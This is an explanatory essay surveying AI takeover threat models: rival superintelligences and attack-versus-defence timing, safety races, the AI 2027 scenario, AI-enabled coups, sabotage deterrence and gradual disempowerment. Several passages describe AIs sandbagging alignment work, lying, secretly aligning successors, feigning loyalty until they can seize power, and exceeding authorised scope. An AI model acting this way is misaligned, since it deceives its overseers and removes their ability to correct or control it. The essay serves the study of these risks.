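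So the case for many rulers depends on how much of the future's value an aligned minority can secure. A tenth of the rulers might protect most of that value if it lies mainly in humans surviving and running their own affairs. But if most of it lies in what happens across billions of galaxies, protecting people on Earth would save almost nothing. In an intermediate case, where value grew with the square root of the aligned share, a tenth of the rulers would preserve about 32, which is much better than the expected value under a single AI. That would still be a catastrophe at α = 50%, but not at α = 90%.

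War or wasteful competition would lower the value of a future ruled by many AIs. If value is proportional to the aligned share and conflict destroys a fifth of that value, rule by many AIs yields a value of only 8. That is worse than gambling on a single AI, and the takeover would then be a catastrophe at α = 90% too.

A commenter on *The Polarity Problem*, the draft in which Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein present the thought experiment, objected that a population with exactly one friendly AI in ten is unlikely. The commenter appealed to a "logistic success curve", an S-shaped relation between how well people do at a task and their chance of success. The chance is close to 0 or 1 on most of such a curve, so nearly all AIs will be aligned or hardly any will, depending on whether their developers' methods are good enough.

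The thought experiment has a serious problem. A forecaster who gives each AI a 10% chance of being aligned may expect one in ten to be aligned, or may simply be unsure whether the available methods work. In the second case, there is a 10% chance that every AI is aligned and a 90% chance that none is, so having many rulers gives people no extra protection and adds the risk of war. The thought experiment works better if the AIs come from developers with very different methods, but Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that such variety could make it harder to align different AIs with the same technique.

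### The Lag-Attack-Defense model

Most of *The Polarity Problem* is about whether rule by one AI or by many is more likely. It starts from the idea that the first powerful AI would want to disable any rival able to interfere with its plans. A second AI would want to prepare a defence before it was attacked.

An attack here means anything that permanently disempowers a rival with no defence in place. Takeoff is the period between an AI coming into existence and its being free to pursue its goals and able to prepare an attack or a defence. The model has four quantities:

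- Takeoff time (TT) is how long takeoff lasts, and is the same for both AIs.
- Lag time (LT) is how much later the second AI begins its takeoff.
- Attack time (AT) is how long an AI needs after takeoff to plan and carry out an attack.
- Defence time (DT) is how long an AI needs after takeoff to plan and set up a defence.

Counting from the start of the first AI's takeoff, its attack comes after TT + AT. The second AI's defence is ready after LT + TT + DT. One AI therefore prevails if:

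TT + AT < LT + TT + DT

Takeoff time appears on both sides and cancels out, which leaves:

AT < LT + DT

The first AI wins if its attack takes less time than the second AI's lag in starting plus the time the second AI needs to defend itself. If the attack takes longer, both AIs survive. The second AI can therefore lose even if defending is quicker than attacking.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give two numerical examples, shown here with days as the unit.

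| Lag time | Attack time | Defence time | Lag plus defence | Result | Probability that one AI prevails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 6 | 3 | 63 | The attack comes 57 days before the defence is ready | Almost 100% |
| 15 | 30 | 3 | 18 | The defence is ready 12 days before the attack | About 0.3% |

Each quantity is uncertain, so the probabilities are based on a bell curve around its value in the table, with a standard deviation, or typical error, of 1 or 3 days. In the second example, the defence is ready 12 days before the attack on average and the combined standard deviation is about 4.4 days, so the attack would very rarely come first.

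These probabilities are extreme because the assumed uncertainty is so small. Changing only the lag in the second example, from 15 days to 30, would raise the probability that one AI prevails from 0.3% to about 75%. Nobody can predict the lag between rival superintelligences to within a couple of weeks, so a forecaster should use much wider ranges, which would usually give less extreme probabilities.

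A forecaster who can't give ranges for the lag, the attack time and the defence time can still compare them. One AI always prevails if an attack takes less time than a defence, or less time than the lag. In an example where the lag is probably months and an attack or defence takes days, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give a 92% probability that at least one of these conditions holds. The probability that one AI prevails could be higher, because the lag and the defence could together take longer than the attack even if neither does alone.

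They argue provisionally that both conditions are fairly likely. In cybersecurity, attackers have an advantage when both sides invest little. If each side finds one weakness in the defender's system, the two weaknesses will probably be different, and the attack will then succeed. The advantage may move to the defender when both sides invest heavily, because the defender can then find and fix nearly every weakness. It is unclear which case better describes a superintelligence protecting itself. The lag could be long if AI improves in sudden jumps, but should be shorter if many developers are close to the frontier.

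*AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* instead suggests that delays in training and construction make a single winner less likely. It argues that a leader can turn a small lead into a large one only if it can double its abilities in much less time than its rivals need to catch up. Training a new model often takes three to six months, and adding chips and power stations also takes months or years. According to the essay, an AI able to improve itself without retraining might escape these limits.

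### Which assumptions decide the result

The simple model leaves out a lot. It has only two AIs, and each knows which is ahead. They can't bargain, and each acts once, without seeing what the other has chosen. The leader is always the attacker and the other is always the defender. An attack succeeds if and only if no defence is ready.

In the simple model, takeoff time doesn't matter because the result of an attack is all-or-nothing. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein contrast this with an example from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which one project starts six months ahead of another. Each needs nine months to reach a point where progress speeds up, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. The leader therefore becomes strongly superintelligent three months before its rival's progress speeds up, and Bostrom concludes that this gives the leader a decisive strategic advantage.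 In the simple model, a gap in ability matters only if it changes the time needed to attack or defend. But if a stronger attacker is more likely to succeed, the speed and shape of takeoff do matter.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also consider an AI that weighs up whether to attack. Let p be its estimate of its chance of winning. It attacks if:

p × (value of winning) + (1 − p) × (value of failing) > value of not attacking

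Suppose the leading AI values winning at 100 and not attacking at 50. If it values a failed attack at 40, because its rivals would do little in response, it attacks whenever its chance of winning is above about 17%. If it values a failed attack at 0, because they would retaliate severely, it attacks only when that chance is above 50%. With these numbers, the threat of severe retaliation would deter a leader whose chance of winning was between about 17% and 50%, but not one that would probably win.

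Adding more AIs also helps preserve a balance of power, as Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein explain, because an AI that wants to rule alone must defeat every rival. If the leading AI had a 92% chance against each of ten rivals, and the chances were independent, it would have only a 43% chance of defeating them all. An AI that doesn't know whether it is ahead has another reason for caution, since a rival might destroy it while it prepared to attack.

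The commenter on the draft expected more realistic models to favour the leader, which could use its information and resources in many more ways than a single attack. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner likewise expect a slightly more intelligent AI to widen its lead until it dominates. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* mainly replies that the weaker AIs would anticipate this. In strategy games such as *Civilization*, a leading player can often defeat any one opponent, but human opponents usually form an alliance before it can defeat them all. The essay argues that AIs could hold off a leader in the same way for a long time unless growth was extremely fast. The comparison gives this view some support, but a game gives its players time to notice the danger and negotiate, which a superintelligence might not do.

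AIs might also avoid war by making a deal. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein doubt this, drawing on Fearon's work on why rational states sometimes fight. Each side may have reason to hide its strength and may be unable to trust the other's promises. If the weaker AI handed over resources to avoid an attack, the stronger AI could take them and still attack later. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein allow that large enough gains from trade might give the stronger AI a reason to keep its word.

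The draft's commenter suggested that AIs might be able to make agreements they cannot break. Millidge thinks they might read each other's thoughts, which would make lying very hard, or merge into one mind. Any of these abilities could turn many AI powers into one without a war. The resulting ruler would differ from an AI that had won by force, because no AI would agree to join unless the shared goals included some of its own. In the thought experiment, the aligned tenth might then keep a tenth of the influence under a single ruler and avoid the damage of war. If that share was too small to protect people, the peaceful merger would still be an existential catastrophe at α = 50%.

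## How a bid for supremacy by one nation can end in catastrophe

A government that wants to dominate the world with a superintelligence has to build it and then keep control of it. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, describes two groups of experts who disagree about the second step. Those who hold the "dominance doctrine" expect the first state with superintelligence to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Those who hold the "extinction doctrine" largely agree about how fast AI will improve and how powerful it will become, but they expect humans to lose control of it. Both groups think people could not regain control of a misaligned superintelligence, but they disagree about whether anyone will learn to align one in time. They can therefore predict opposite results for the same national project.

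### Where the success stories go wrong

*Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* includes two stories in which one nation's bid succeeds. In story 1A, a state with nuclear weapons secretly builds superintelligence, gains a large lead and can demand whatever it likes from other countries. In story 1B, rivals discover the project before it gives the leading state a decisive advantage. That state offers them token concessions, and they accept because they underestimate how dangerous a hostile superintelligence would be. The state uses the extra months to finish the project in secret.

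Story 3A ends in catastrophe. A state tries to gain a decisive advantage in secret and extremely quickly, so its AI project cuts corners on safety and puts too little of its research into alignment. The project produces a misaligned superintelligence that disempowers or kills everyone.

Stories 1A and 3A begin the same way and first differ in how the project divides its researchers and computing power between making the AI more capable and making it safe. A project that fears losing will be tempted to put nearly everything into capability. People outside the project may not notice the difference, because a misaligned AI that hides its goals can look just like an aligned one.

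Secrecy makes mistakes harder to catch because fewer people can check the work. In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed fictional scenario, the leading American company has only about ten experienced alignment researchers with access to its most secret work. The forum post also suggests that a state could use earlier AI systems to keep its project hidden, since they would be good at information security and persuasion. Those systems would then help decide what outsiders learn about them.

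As the AI improves, the project comes to rely on it for research and weapons. Amadori and colleagues report that experts consider such reliance especially likely in military settings, where commanders may fear falling behind less hesitant rivals. In both success stories, the state's advantage consists largely of its AI's abilities, such as running autonomous weapons or defending against nuclear missiles. If the AI is misaligned, it gains a decisive advantage when the state does, or slightly earlier.

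By then there may be no time to correct a mistake. In story 1B, the concessions give the project several more months. The post cites the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme as one reason this is plausible, since two years passed between a defector revealing the programme and foreign governments carrying out inspections. But the project uses the extra months to increase its AI's capability. The concessions also pacify its rivals, the only outsiders who might have forced it to stop, so if its AI is misaligned, the success of the diplomacy turns story 1B into story 3A.

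### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to show why a project might skimp on safety even though its leaders know the danger. In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random from between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first. That AI is a success with probability equal to the winning team's s, and otherwise a disaster.

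Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

µ measures how much ability matters compared with taking risks. When µ is small, the teams are all about equally capable, and the easiest way to get ahead is to skip precautions. When µ is large, skipping them makes little difference.

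Suppose there are two fully hostile teams (e = 1), with µ = 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If both choose complete safety, each has a 50% chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.5. But a team that lowers its safety to 0.9 raises its chance of winning to 59.5% and its expected payoff to 0.595 × 0.9, or about 0.54. The other team has the same incentive, so both keep cutting safety.

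They stop at s = 0.5, where each has an expected payoff of 0.25. A team that cut safety further, to 0.4, would get about 0.238, and one that raised it back to 0.6 would get about 0.243. Neither team can gain by changing only its own safety level, so this is a Nash equilibrium. The chance of disaster is now 50%, and both teams are worse off than if they had stayed safe.

The general result depends on what the teams know:

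- If nobody knows any team's capability, every team chooses s = µ/(en), or complete safety if that comes to more than 1.
- If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), again up to 1. Weaker teams take more risks.
- If everyone knows everything, the most capable team wins and chooses s = Δ/e, up to 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team.

In the last case, the size of the leader's lead limits how careful it can be. If it took more precautions than its lead allows, the second team would gain by cutting its own safety enough to overtake it. A lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of 0.3 under full enmity, and 0.6 if enmity falls to 0.5.

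The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to four cases.

| Case | Chance of disaster if no capabilities are known | If each team knows only its own | If all capabilities are known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Less enmity between teams always reduces the danger, and so does making capability more important. Adding teams usually increases the danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability is very important (µ is large). In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when more teams are racing.

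More surprisingly, the race is safest when nobody knows any team's capability. But a secret project knows a good deal about its own progress, so it is closer to the second column of percentages than to the first. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and reach agreements. The model leaves out the main drawback of secrecy in story 3A, which is that outsiders can't find the project's mistakes.

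The percentages aren't forecasts, because nobody knows the values of µ and e for a real race, and a "disaster" in the model need not be existential. The model also leaves out attacks between teams and agreements to slow down. It is most useful for showing that a race can be very dangerous even when every team understands the risk and would prefer that all of them were careful.

### One vote in *AI 2027*

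*AI 2027* is a month-by-month scenario of such a race, in which the fictional company OpenBrain leads its Chinese rival, DeepCent. By September 2027, OpenBrain has 300,000 copies of an AI called Agent-4, which make a year's progress in AI algorithms every week. Agent-4 is misaligned because OpenBrain trained it mostly to succeed at difficult tasks and could check its honesty only in narrow areas. It plans to align its successor to itself.

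OpenBrain's staff find signs of this. When they add random noise to Agent-4, it does better at some alignment research, as if it had been deliberately doing that work badly. Tools for reading its internal states suggest that it often thinks about deception and AI takeover. But each sign could have an innocent explanation, and Agent-4 already runs the company's cybersecurity because OpenBrain fears Chinese hackers.

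In AI 2027, a committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4. Worried researchers say that the whole project depends on a system that may be working against it. Others reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind. According to the scenario's summary, the committee members also stand to lose a lot of power if they slow down. The committee votes 6–4 to continue in one of the story's two endings and 6–4 to slow down in the other.

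If the committee continues, OpenBrain makes some quick fixes and the warning signs disappear. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to most senior officials, and by the end of 2027 humans have probably lost their last chance to keep control. Agent-5 then persuades the American military that China is building terrifying weapons, while China's AI makes the same argument about America in Beijing. Both armies hand over more and more to their AI systems.

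In 2029 the two countries' AI systems arrange a peace treaty and replace themselves with a joint successor, which is supposed to serve both countries but instead serves the systems that designed it. The successor kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030, after its factories run out of room. The American bid for supremacy therefore ends with rule by a single AI.

If the committee slows down, OpenBrain first stops Agent-4's copies from sharing memories. It brings in several dozen outside experts, who question the copies separately and catch them telling contradictory lies. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds Safer-1, which reasons in readable English. Safer-1 is also misaligned, but it can't hide its plans, and researchers use what they learn from it to build an aligned successor.

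OpenBrain loses its lead in the slowdown because Safer-1 speeds up research by a factor of 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4. The United States recovers by merging its AI companies' computing power, which gives OpenBrain five times as much as DeepCent. Without this extra computing power, the slowdown might have let China win.

The difference between the endings depends on whether the AI is aligned as well as on the vote. In April 2028, the researchers in the slowdown ending have to judge whether the superintelligent Safer-4 is aligned, using tests written mostly by AI systems. Some ask for more time, but DeepCent is close behind and the project goes ahead. The committee in the other ending made the same choice about Agent-4, but this time it turns out well because Safer-4 really is aligned.

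Kokotajlo and colleagues first wrote the race ending, which seemed most plausible to them. They then looked for the most likely way humans could keep control from the same starting point, and they say this second ending is not a recommendation. A scenario is weak evidence about probabilities, because its writers choose every event. It is useful for showing how people could lose control through decisions that each seem reasonable, without any AI having to escape from a data centre.

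The race is closer in a later scenario, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), where OpenBrain has two strong American competitors, each only a month behind. According to Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader with such a small advantage would have to take even fewer precautions to stay ahead.

### Whether developers slow down in practice

Decisions by AI companies in 2026 give some idea of how a real committee might vote. Semafor reported in February that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The race model predicts much the same, since in that model the leader's precautions depend on how far ahead it is.

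OpenAI's behaviour is evidence, however, that racing companies can stop when their systems misbehave in obvious ways. It paused part of its training for two weeks in August after its agents attacked Hugging Face. In September it announced a wider pause, and Reuters reported that it had shelved the release of a new model because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

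The choice in *AI 2027* is harder. Agent-4 has done nothing obviously wrong, and its developers believe that a pause could give a foreign rival control of the future. Pauses also lose more progress as AI speeds up research. At Agent-4's pace, a two-week pause would lose two years of progress. Commercial pauses in 2026 are therefore weak evidence of what a government would do near the end of a military race.

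Some people who worry about such a race want governments to slow it before that point. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July on an essay recommending that the United States and China agree to a verified slowdown, which would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

### War might come first

Rivals may attack before a bid for supremacy succeeds. The forum post describes a scenario in which intelligence officials tell their country's leaders that another state will have superintelligence within three months, along with technology that can disable the country's nuclear forces. The author expects tensions worse than those at the peak of the Cold War, so that an accident or a deliberate decision could start a nuclear war. The summary of *AI 2027* concludes that a race to superintelligence will end in war, a deal or "effective surrender".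 In the scenario, the Pentagon draws up plans to attack Chinese data centres, and Chinese hawks want action against Taiwan, which makes most of America's AI chips.

A preventive war could stop an AI takeover by destroying the project that would have caused it. If the war went nuclear, it would be a horrific disaster, but the post treats it as a delay and not an existential catastrophe. On that view, war reduces the probability of existential catastrophe only if the survivors handle superintelligence better than people would have without the war. They might, having seen where a race can lead, but they might also be poorer and more suspicious of each other, and so race harder.

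Fear of war can also cause a takeover even if no war happens. Neither ending of *AI 2027* includes a war between the great powers. In the race ending, both armies give their AI systems control of weapons because each fears the other.

### A misaligned AI might not seize power

Story 3A assumes that a misaligned superintelligence would take control from its makers. But as Thorstad argues, an AI could find power useful without being willing to disempower humanity to get it.

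Thorstad accepts that training can go wrong. Developers rewarded one system for reducing the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see, and it put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, learned to collect keys and ignore the chests. But these systems were very simple, and Thorstad expects more capable ones to make such mistakes less often, because they train in a much wider range of situations and can explain why these are mistakes.

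Agent-4 is much more extreme than any of these. It likes succeeding at tasks and advancing AI research, and treats everything else as an annoying constraint. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain how training might produce such a system, but they can't show that it would. If Thorstad is right, many rushed projects would produce AI systems with odd preferences but no wish to rule the world.

This is less reassuring in a race, because broad training helps only if developers notice the failures that remain, and a hurried project has less time to look for them. An AI may also end up in charge with very little ambition. Agent-5, for example, gets most of its power from officials who want to give it more responsibility. Killing everyone would still require the extreme indifference that Thorstad doubts. Under the forum post's rule, however, permanent disempowerment is enough to count as existential catastrophe,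 and people could bring that about largely by themselves.

### When a few people win

If the AI does what its makers want, the bid for supremacy has succeeded, and a few people may be able to rule the world for as long as they like.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) explains why AI could make this possible even in an established democracy. Every dictator so far has needed soldiers, officials and workers, who could refuse to cooperate. AI systems loyal to one person could replace all of them. For example, a government in a tense military rivalry might rush robot soldiers into service after training them to obey both the law and the head of state. If nobody had decided which should take priority, the robots might follow an illegal order to seize power.

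The loyalty could also be secret. The head of an AI company could replace employees with obedient AI systems and tell them to make the next generation secretly loyal to the company's head. That generation would do the same to the one after it, until secretly loyal systems were running the army. Amadori and colleagues add that an engineer or hackers could insert a hidden backdoor. They call the result a "snap coup", because whoever controlled a superintelligence could overturn any existing authority.

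A few people might have exclusive access to the most capable AI. They could use it to design weapons, hack into military robots or plan a political campaign. Forethought points out that they might not need to control the whole army, since coups have succeeded with only a few battalions.

A race between nations makes all three routes easier. It gives governments a reason to concentrate computing power in one project, keep that project's abilities secret and deploy AI quickly in the armed forces. Forethought notes that if one country gained extreme dominance over the others, whoever seized power there could effectively control the whole world.

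The forum post suggests that secrecy also affects which countries are likely to win. A state can hide a project more easily if it is willing to restrict its employees' movements and communications around the clock, which favours governments that care less about personal freedom. This advantage may shrink once AI does most of the work, because a project could then treat its staff well and tell very few of them about the plan, though that would leave fewer people who could object to it.

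### A unipolar success or an existential catastrophe

The forum post counts rule by the winning nation as a unipolar outcome, and there are good reasons to distinguish it from an AI takeover. Humans still decide what happens, so humanity is not disenfranchised in Bales's sense. Human rulers probably share more of humanity's values than a misaligned AI would, and they may be open to persuasion. They could also govern well. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the committee's AI helps end poverty and cure many diseases, and most people are much better off than they had expected in 2025.

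The author considers this ending closest to story 1B, a unipolar outcome. But Rodriguez and Cox, introducing the 2026 follow-up *AI 2040: Plan A*, describe *AI 2027* as ending in human extinction or "an irreversible concentration of power", and they don't treat the second ending as a success.

One nation's supremacy could count as an existential catastrophe because nobody else could remove its rulers, however badly they behaved. Past dictatorships have ended when supporters turned on the dictator, when foreign armies invaded or when the dictator died without a strong successor. Forethought argues that AI could replace even a ruler's closest allies and keep pursuing the ruler's goals far into the future. Ordinary people would then have as little say over the future as they would under a ruling AI, even though their ruler would be human. If the regime realized only a small part of the future's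 value, it would fail Greaves's test, just as her example of a dictatorship with a slight chance of escape does.

Much depends on whether anyone inside the regime can restrain the others. In the slowdown ending, some committee members fantasise about taking over the world, but every member can read the records of what the others ask the AI. The committee gives both parties in the 2028 election equal access to AI advice, partly because some members have ideals and partly because others might expose an unfair arrangement. These checks are fragile, and a single person controlling the same AI would face none of them. Both cases still fit the post's definition of a unipolar outcome.

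We could distinguish these worlds with a list that let one world have both labels. Permanent ruin under a single ruler would be both unipolar and an existential catastrophe, while rule by a committee that shared its power and kept its mistakes reversible would only be unipolar.

Some coups would also fail to leave humans in charge. Forethought warns that plotters might unknowingly use a misaligned AI that only pretends to be loyal, and could rule for a while before it took power for itself. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, the LessWrong page for Forethought's report, thinks plotters would make this easy because they have to trust the AI to seize power for them and can't easily use other people to control it while it does so. The commenter adds that if the AI then handed power back, that would be some evidence that alignment was working.

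The evidence would be weak at first, because a patient AI might wait. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the AI waits for years after it could have won, and most people conclude that alignment has been solved. A new dictator could make the same mistake. Everyone else would think a human ruled the world, even though the catastrophe had already happened.

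## How shared power among nations can end in catastrophe

Governments that share power have less reason to rush than one trying to rule the rest, so they can spend longer making AI safe. But they still have to build superintelligence together or stop one another from building it alone, and either plan can fail. Even if they stay at peace, they could gradually lose control to AI systems that never seize power.

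### Four attempts at a balance

*Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* includes four stories in which no nation ends up dominating the others. The post describes only the successful versions, but according to a footnote, nearly any of them can turn into a catastrophe. The table lists steps at which each plan could fail.

| Story | Plan | Step that could fail | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
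| 2A: joint project | The states with nuclear weapons move all frontier AI development into one complex of data centres, under inspection. They build a superintelligence that aims to please all their governments. | The shared AI is misaligned, or inspectors miss a secret project. | Rule by one AI, or a new race |
| 2B: forced concessions | Rivals discover a secret project and threaten its government until it joins a joint one. | The leader keeps a hidden copy of its AI, or refuses to give in. | One nation's supremacy, or war |
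| 2C: self-disarmament | A government gains a decisive strategic advantage, then uses its superintelligence to give all humans a roughly equal say. | The government keeps its advantage, or the AI ignores the plan. | Supremacy for one nation or for the AI |
| 2D: mutual sabotage | The leading nations stay about equally powerful by threatening each other's AI projects. They then sign a treaty that superintelligences enforce. | One nation pulls ahead before the treaty, or the enforcers only appear to obey it. | War, one nation's supremacy or an AI takeover |

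Joint ownership of an AI gives researchers more time to align it, but doesn't solve the problem of how to do so. If the shared system in story 2A is misaligned, no rival system can check it, because the members have agreed not to build one. An attempt to keep several nations in power would then end in rule by a single AI. The goal of pleasing governments is also risky, because the AI might pursue it by running their countries well, but could also control what officials learn or help easily pleased people into office.

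Inspectors have to catch every serious attempt to cheat. Suppose each of the nine nuclear-armed states has a 1% chance per year of hiding a dangerous project from inspectors. If these chances are independent, there is about a 60% chance that at least one state succeeds within ten years. A large data centre is hard to hide, but a thief could easily carry away a copy of an AI's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned.

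Story 2B begins much like story 1B, in which rivals discover a project and accept token concessions from it. In 2B, the rivals insist on real concessions. Even so, the resulting joint project may inherit an AI that its makers built in secret and in a hurry, and that is already misaligned.

Self-disarmament is an exception among multipolar outcomes because it depends on one government giving up supremacy when nobody can force it to, rather than on verification, international agreements and trust. That government's leaders might sincerely plan to share power once the world was calmer, and then keep finding reasons to wait.

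### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The first stage of Story 2D comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, where Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a form of deterrence they call mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because neither would survive the response. Under MAIM, a state that tries to gain a monopoly on superintelligence can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it is finished.

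Rivals have a reason to do this whether or not they think the project can control its AI. If it can't, everyone is in danger, and if it can, its government may be able to dominate everyone else. They could respond with increasingly severe measures:

- **Espionage:** spies find out what the project is doing and where it is vulnerable.
- **Covert sabotage:** insiders or hackers tamper with the training data or the weights, so that the finished AI performs poorly.
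- **Open cyberattacks:** hackers disable a data centre's cooling or a nearby power plant.
- **Physical attacks:** armed forces strike the data centres, though *Superintelligence Strategy* considers this probably unnecessary.
- **Wider hostilities:** the rival threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think superpowers are already in this situation, because sabotaging an AI project is much easier than protecting one. Missiles can destroy an above-ground data centre. An underground one can take three to five times as long to build and push the project's total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and hackers or disloyal staff could still sabotage it.

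They doubt that states would keep to a voluntary moratorium, because armed forces want the abilities it would ban and each side would suspect the other of secret work. The threat of sabotage gives states a way to enforce restraint and some leverage to demand inspections. AI systems might do these inspections on site, examining a data centre's code and reporting only whether the centre is creating a dangerous new model, which would protect other secrets.

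MAIM also has to be maintained. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that governments make clear in advance how they would escalate, that they build large data centres far from cities, and that they agree not to fortify them. The model for such an agreement is the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each remained vulnerable to the other.

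MAIM can keep the peace only as long as sabotage works. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats mutual deterrence as a way to slow both sides down. But it warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, states could threaten each other only with missile strikes, a situation it considers dangerously unstable.

An agreement not to fortify data centres wouldn't fully solve this, because states have other reasons to secure their AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* itself urges governments to keep model weights from terrorists. Much of the security that stops terrorists would also stop a rival's saboteurs, and better software security doesn't show up in satellite photographs.

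Covert sabotage has another weakness as a deterrent. Training runs are unpredictable, so a saboteur can easily make an attack look like bad luck, and a government that doesn't know it was attacked has no reason to stop training. A government whose training run failed by accident may also blame a rival and retaliate.

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes a "flash war" to show how deterrence can turn a false alarm into a disaster. Two countries use AI to monitor each other's weapons, and each threatens to annihilate the other if it detects an attack. One system malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone. In one version the retaliation is automatic, and in another people carry it out after the system misinforms them. Better sensors would make the mistake less likely, but the mistake is fatal only because each country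 protects itself by threatening annihilation.

A false alarm under MAIM might destroy no more than a training run if the two sides respond with cyberattacks. This is an advantage over nuclear deterrence, but the countries would lose it if cyberattacks stopped working and only missiles remained.

Even a stable standoff would mainly delay superintelligence. According to the forum post, neither MAIM nor a global moratorium is likely to delay it by more than a few decades, so the states would still need the treaty at the end of story 2D.

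MAIM also does little about AI that nobody sees as a threat. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends inspections partly so that states can leave ordinary commercial AI services alone. Yet it warns that society could lose control by handing more and more decisions to automated systems until it couldn't do without them. A government would find nothing to sabotage if its rivals and its own citizens were just using AI to do their work.

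### Losing control without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could permanently lose its influence even if no AI ever tried to take it. They observe that economies, cultures and states currently serve people fairly well, partly because people can vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions depend on human labour and thought. We have never seen how the institutions would operate without that dependence.

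The economy is the easiest case to follow. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the United States' GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to labour. Most people have money to spend because someone needs their work. If AI can do nearly all of that work more cheaply, companies that keep human staff will lose out to those that don't, and money will stop going mainly to workers.

People and companies might also stop investing in skills they expected AI to take over, which would make human workers less competitive even before the AI was ready. In a simple model Kulveit and colleagues use to illustrate the transition, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. Early prosperity would therefore be weak evidence that workers were safe.

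Culture has also depended on people. Harmful ideas can spread, but an idea that destroys the communities holding it tends to disappear with them. If AI systems created most stories and arguments and passed them on to each other, an idea could flourish without any human community to support it.

Kulveit and colleagues give an example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved as an emotional, hostile character called Sydney. The character became famous, so descriptions of it entered the training data of later models. Even models from other companies could then imitate it after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it may be an early case of a cultural pattern that spreads partly because machines reproduce it easily.

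States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and this gives citizens some power even over a dictator. Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. A government funded by taxes on AI companies could be in a similar position. If AI systems also ran its police and army, it would have as little to fear from its citizens as the coup leaders that Forethought describes. Officials might create these conditions without anyone planning a coup, just by looking for cheaper and more efficient ways to govern.

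These institutions may fail to keep each other in check. Kulveit and colleagues argue that if a government taxed AI companies to pay everyone an income, the problem would move from the economy to the state, because citizens would then depend on a government that no longer depended on them. The companies could also use their growing wealth to influence both the government and public opinion. People might notice what was happening and still struggle to stop it, since the institutions they would normally use would be changing too.

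Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. If an economy grows from 100 to 10,000 while the share that humans control falls from 100% to 2%, humans have 200, twice as much as before, but AI systems direct nearly everything else. This disempowerment is relative. It becomes absolute if people can no longer meet their basic needs, perhaps because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. In Bales's terms, humanity is disenfranchised in both cases but incapacitated only in the second.

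A balance of power among nations makes it harder to keep people in control. A government that keeps people in charge of its economy and army may fall behind one that doesn't, and holding back is riskier the more evenly matched the rivals are. A single world government could at least decide to slow down. But it would also need its citizens less once AI did their work, so unifying the world wouldn't remove the danger.

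The process could finish without any nation gaining a decisive strategic advantage. It would not be an AI takeover in the usual sense, since no AI would have seized power, but humanity would still be disempowered, which fits the forum post's third outcome. Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop it, and that making each AI do what its designers intend would not be enough.

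### The production web

Critch tells a more detailed story about how competition between companies could have this effect:

1. Researchers publish an algorithm that combines language and planning. Competing technology companies use it to build software that can manage staff, and managers find that it can do nearly all of their jobs.
2. The software spreads to almost every industry and even replaces some chief executives. Companies that don't use it fall behind.
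3. The most automated companies increasingly trade with each other. They include mines, builders, utilities and robotic factories, and together they form a "production web" that needs nothing from the companies outside it.
4. One of them develops software that can do engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, most of the companies have replaced all their workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.
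5. Goods become very cheap. The companies stop using banks because human bankers are too slow, so regulators can no longer follow the money. Courts can't easily act either, because competition law looks for harm to consumers and consumers are doing well.
6. People eventually realize that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival. By then the factories are too well defended to shut down, and people depend on them for basic needs.
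7. The companies gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until nobody can survive.

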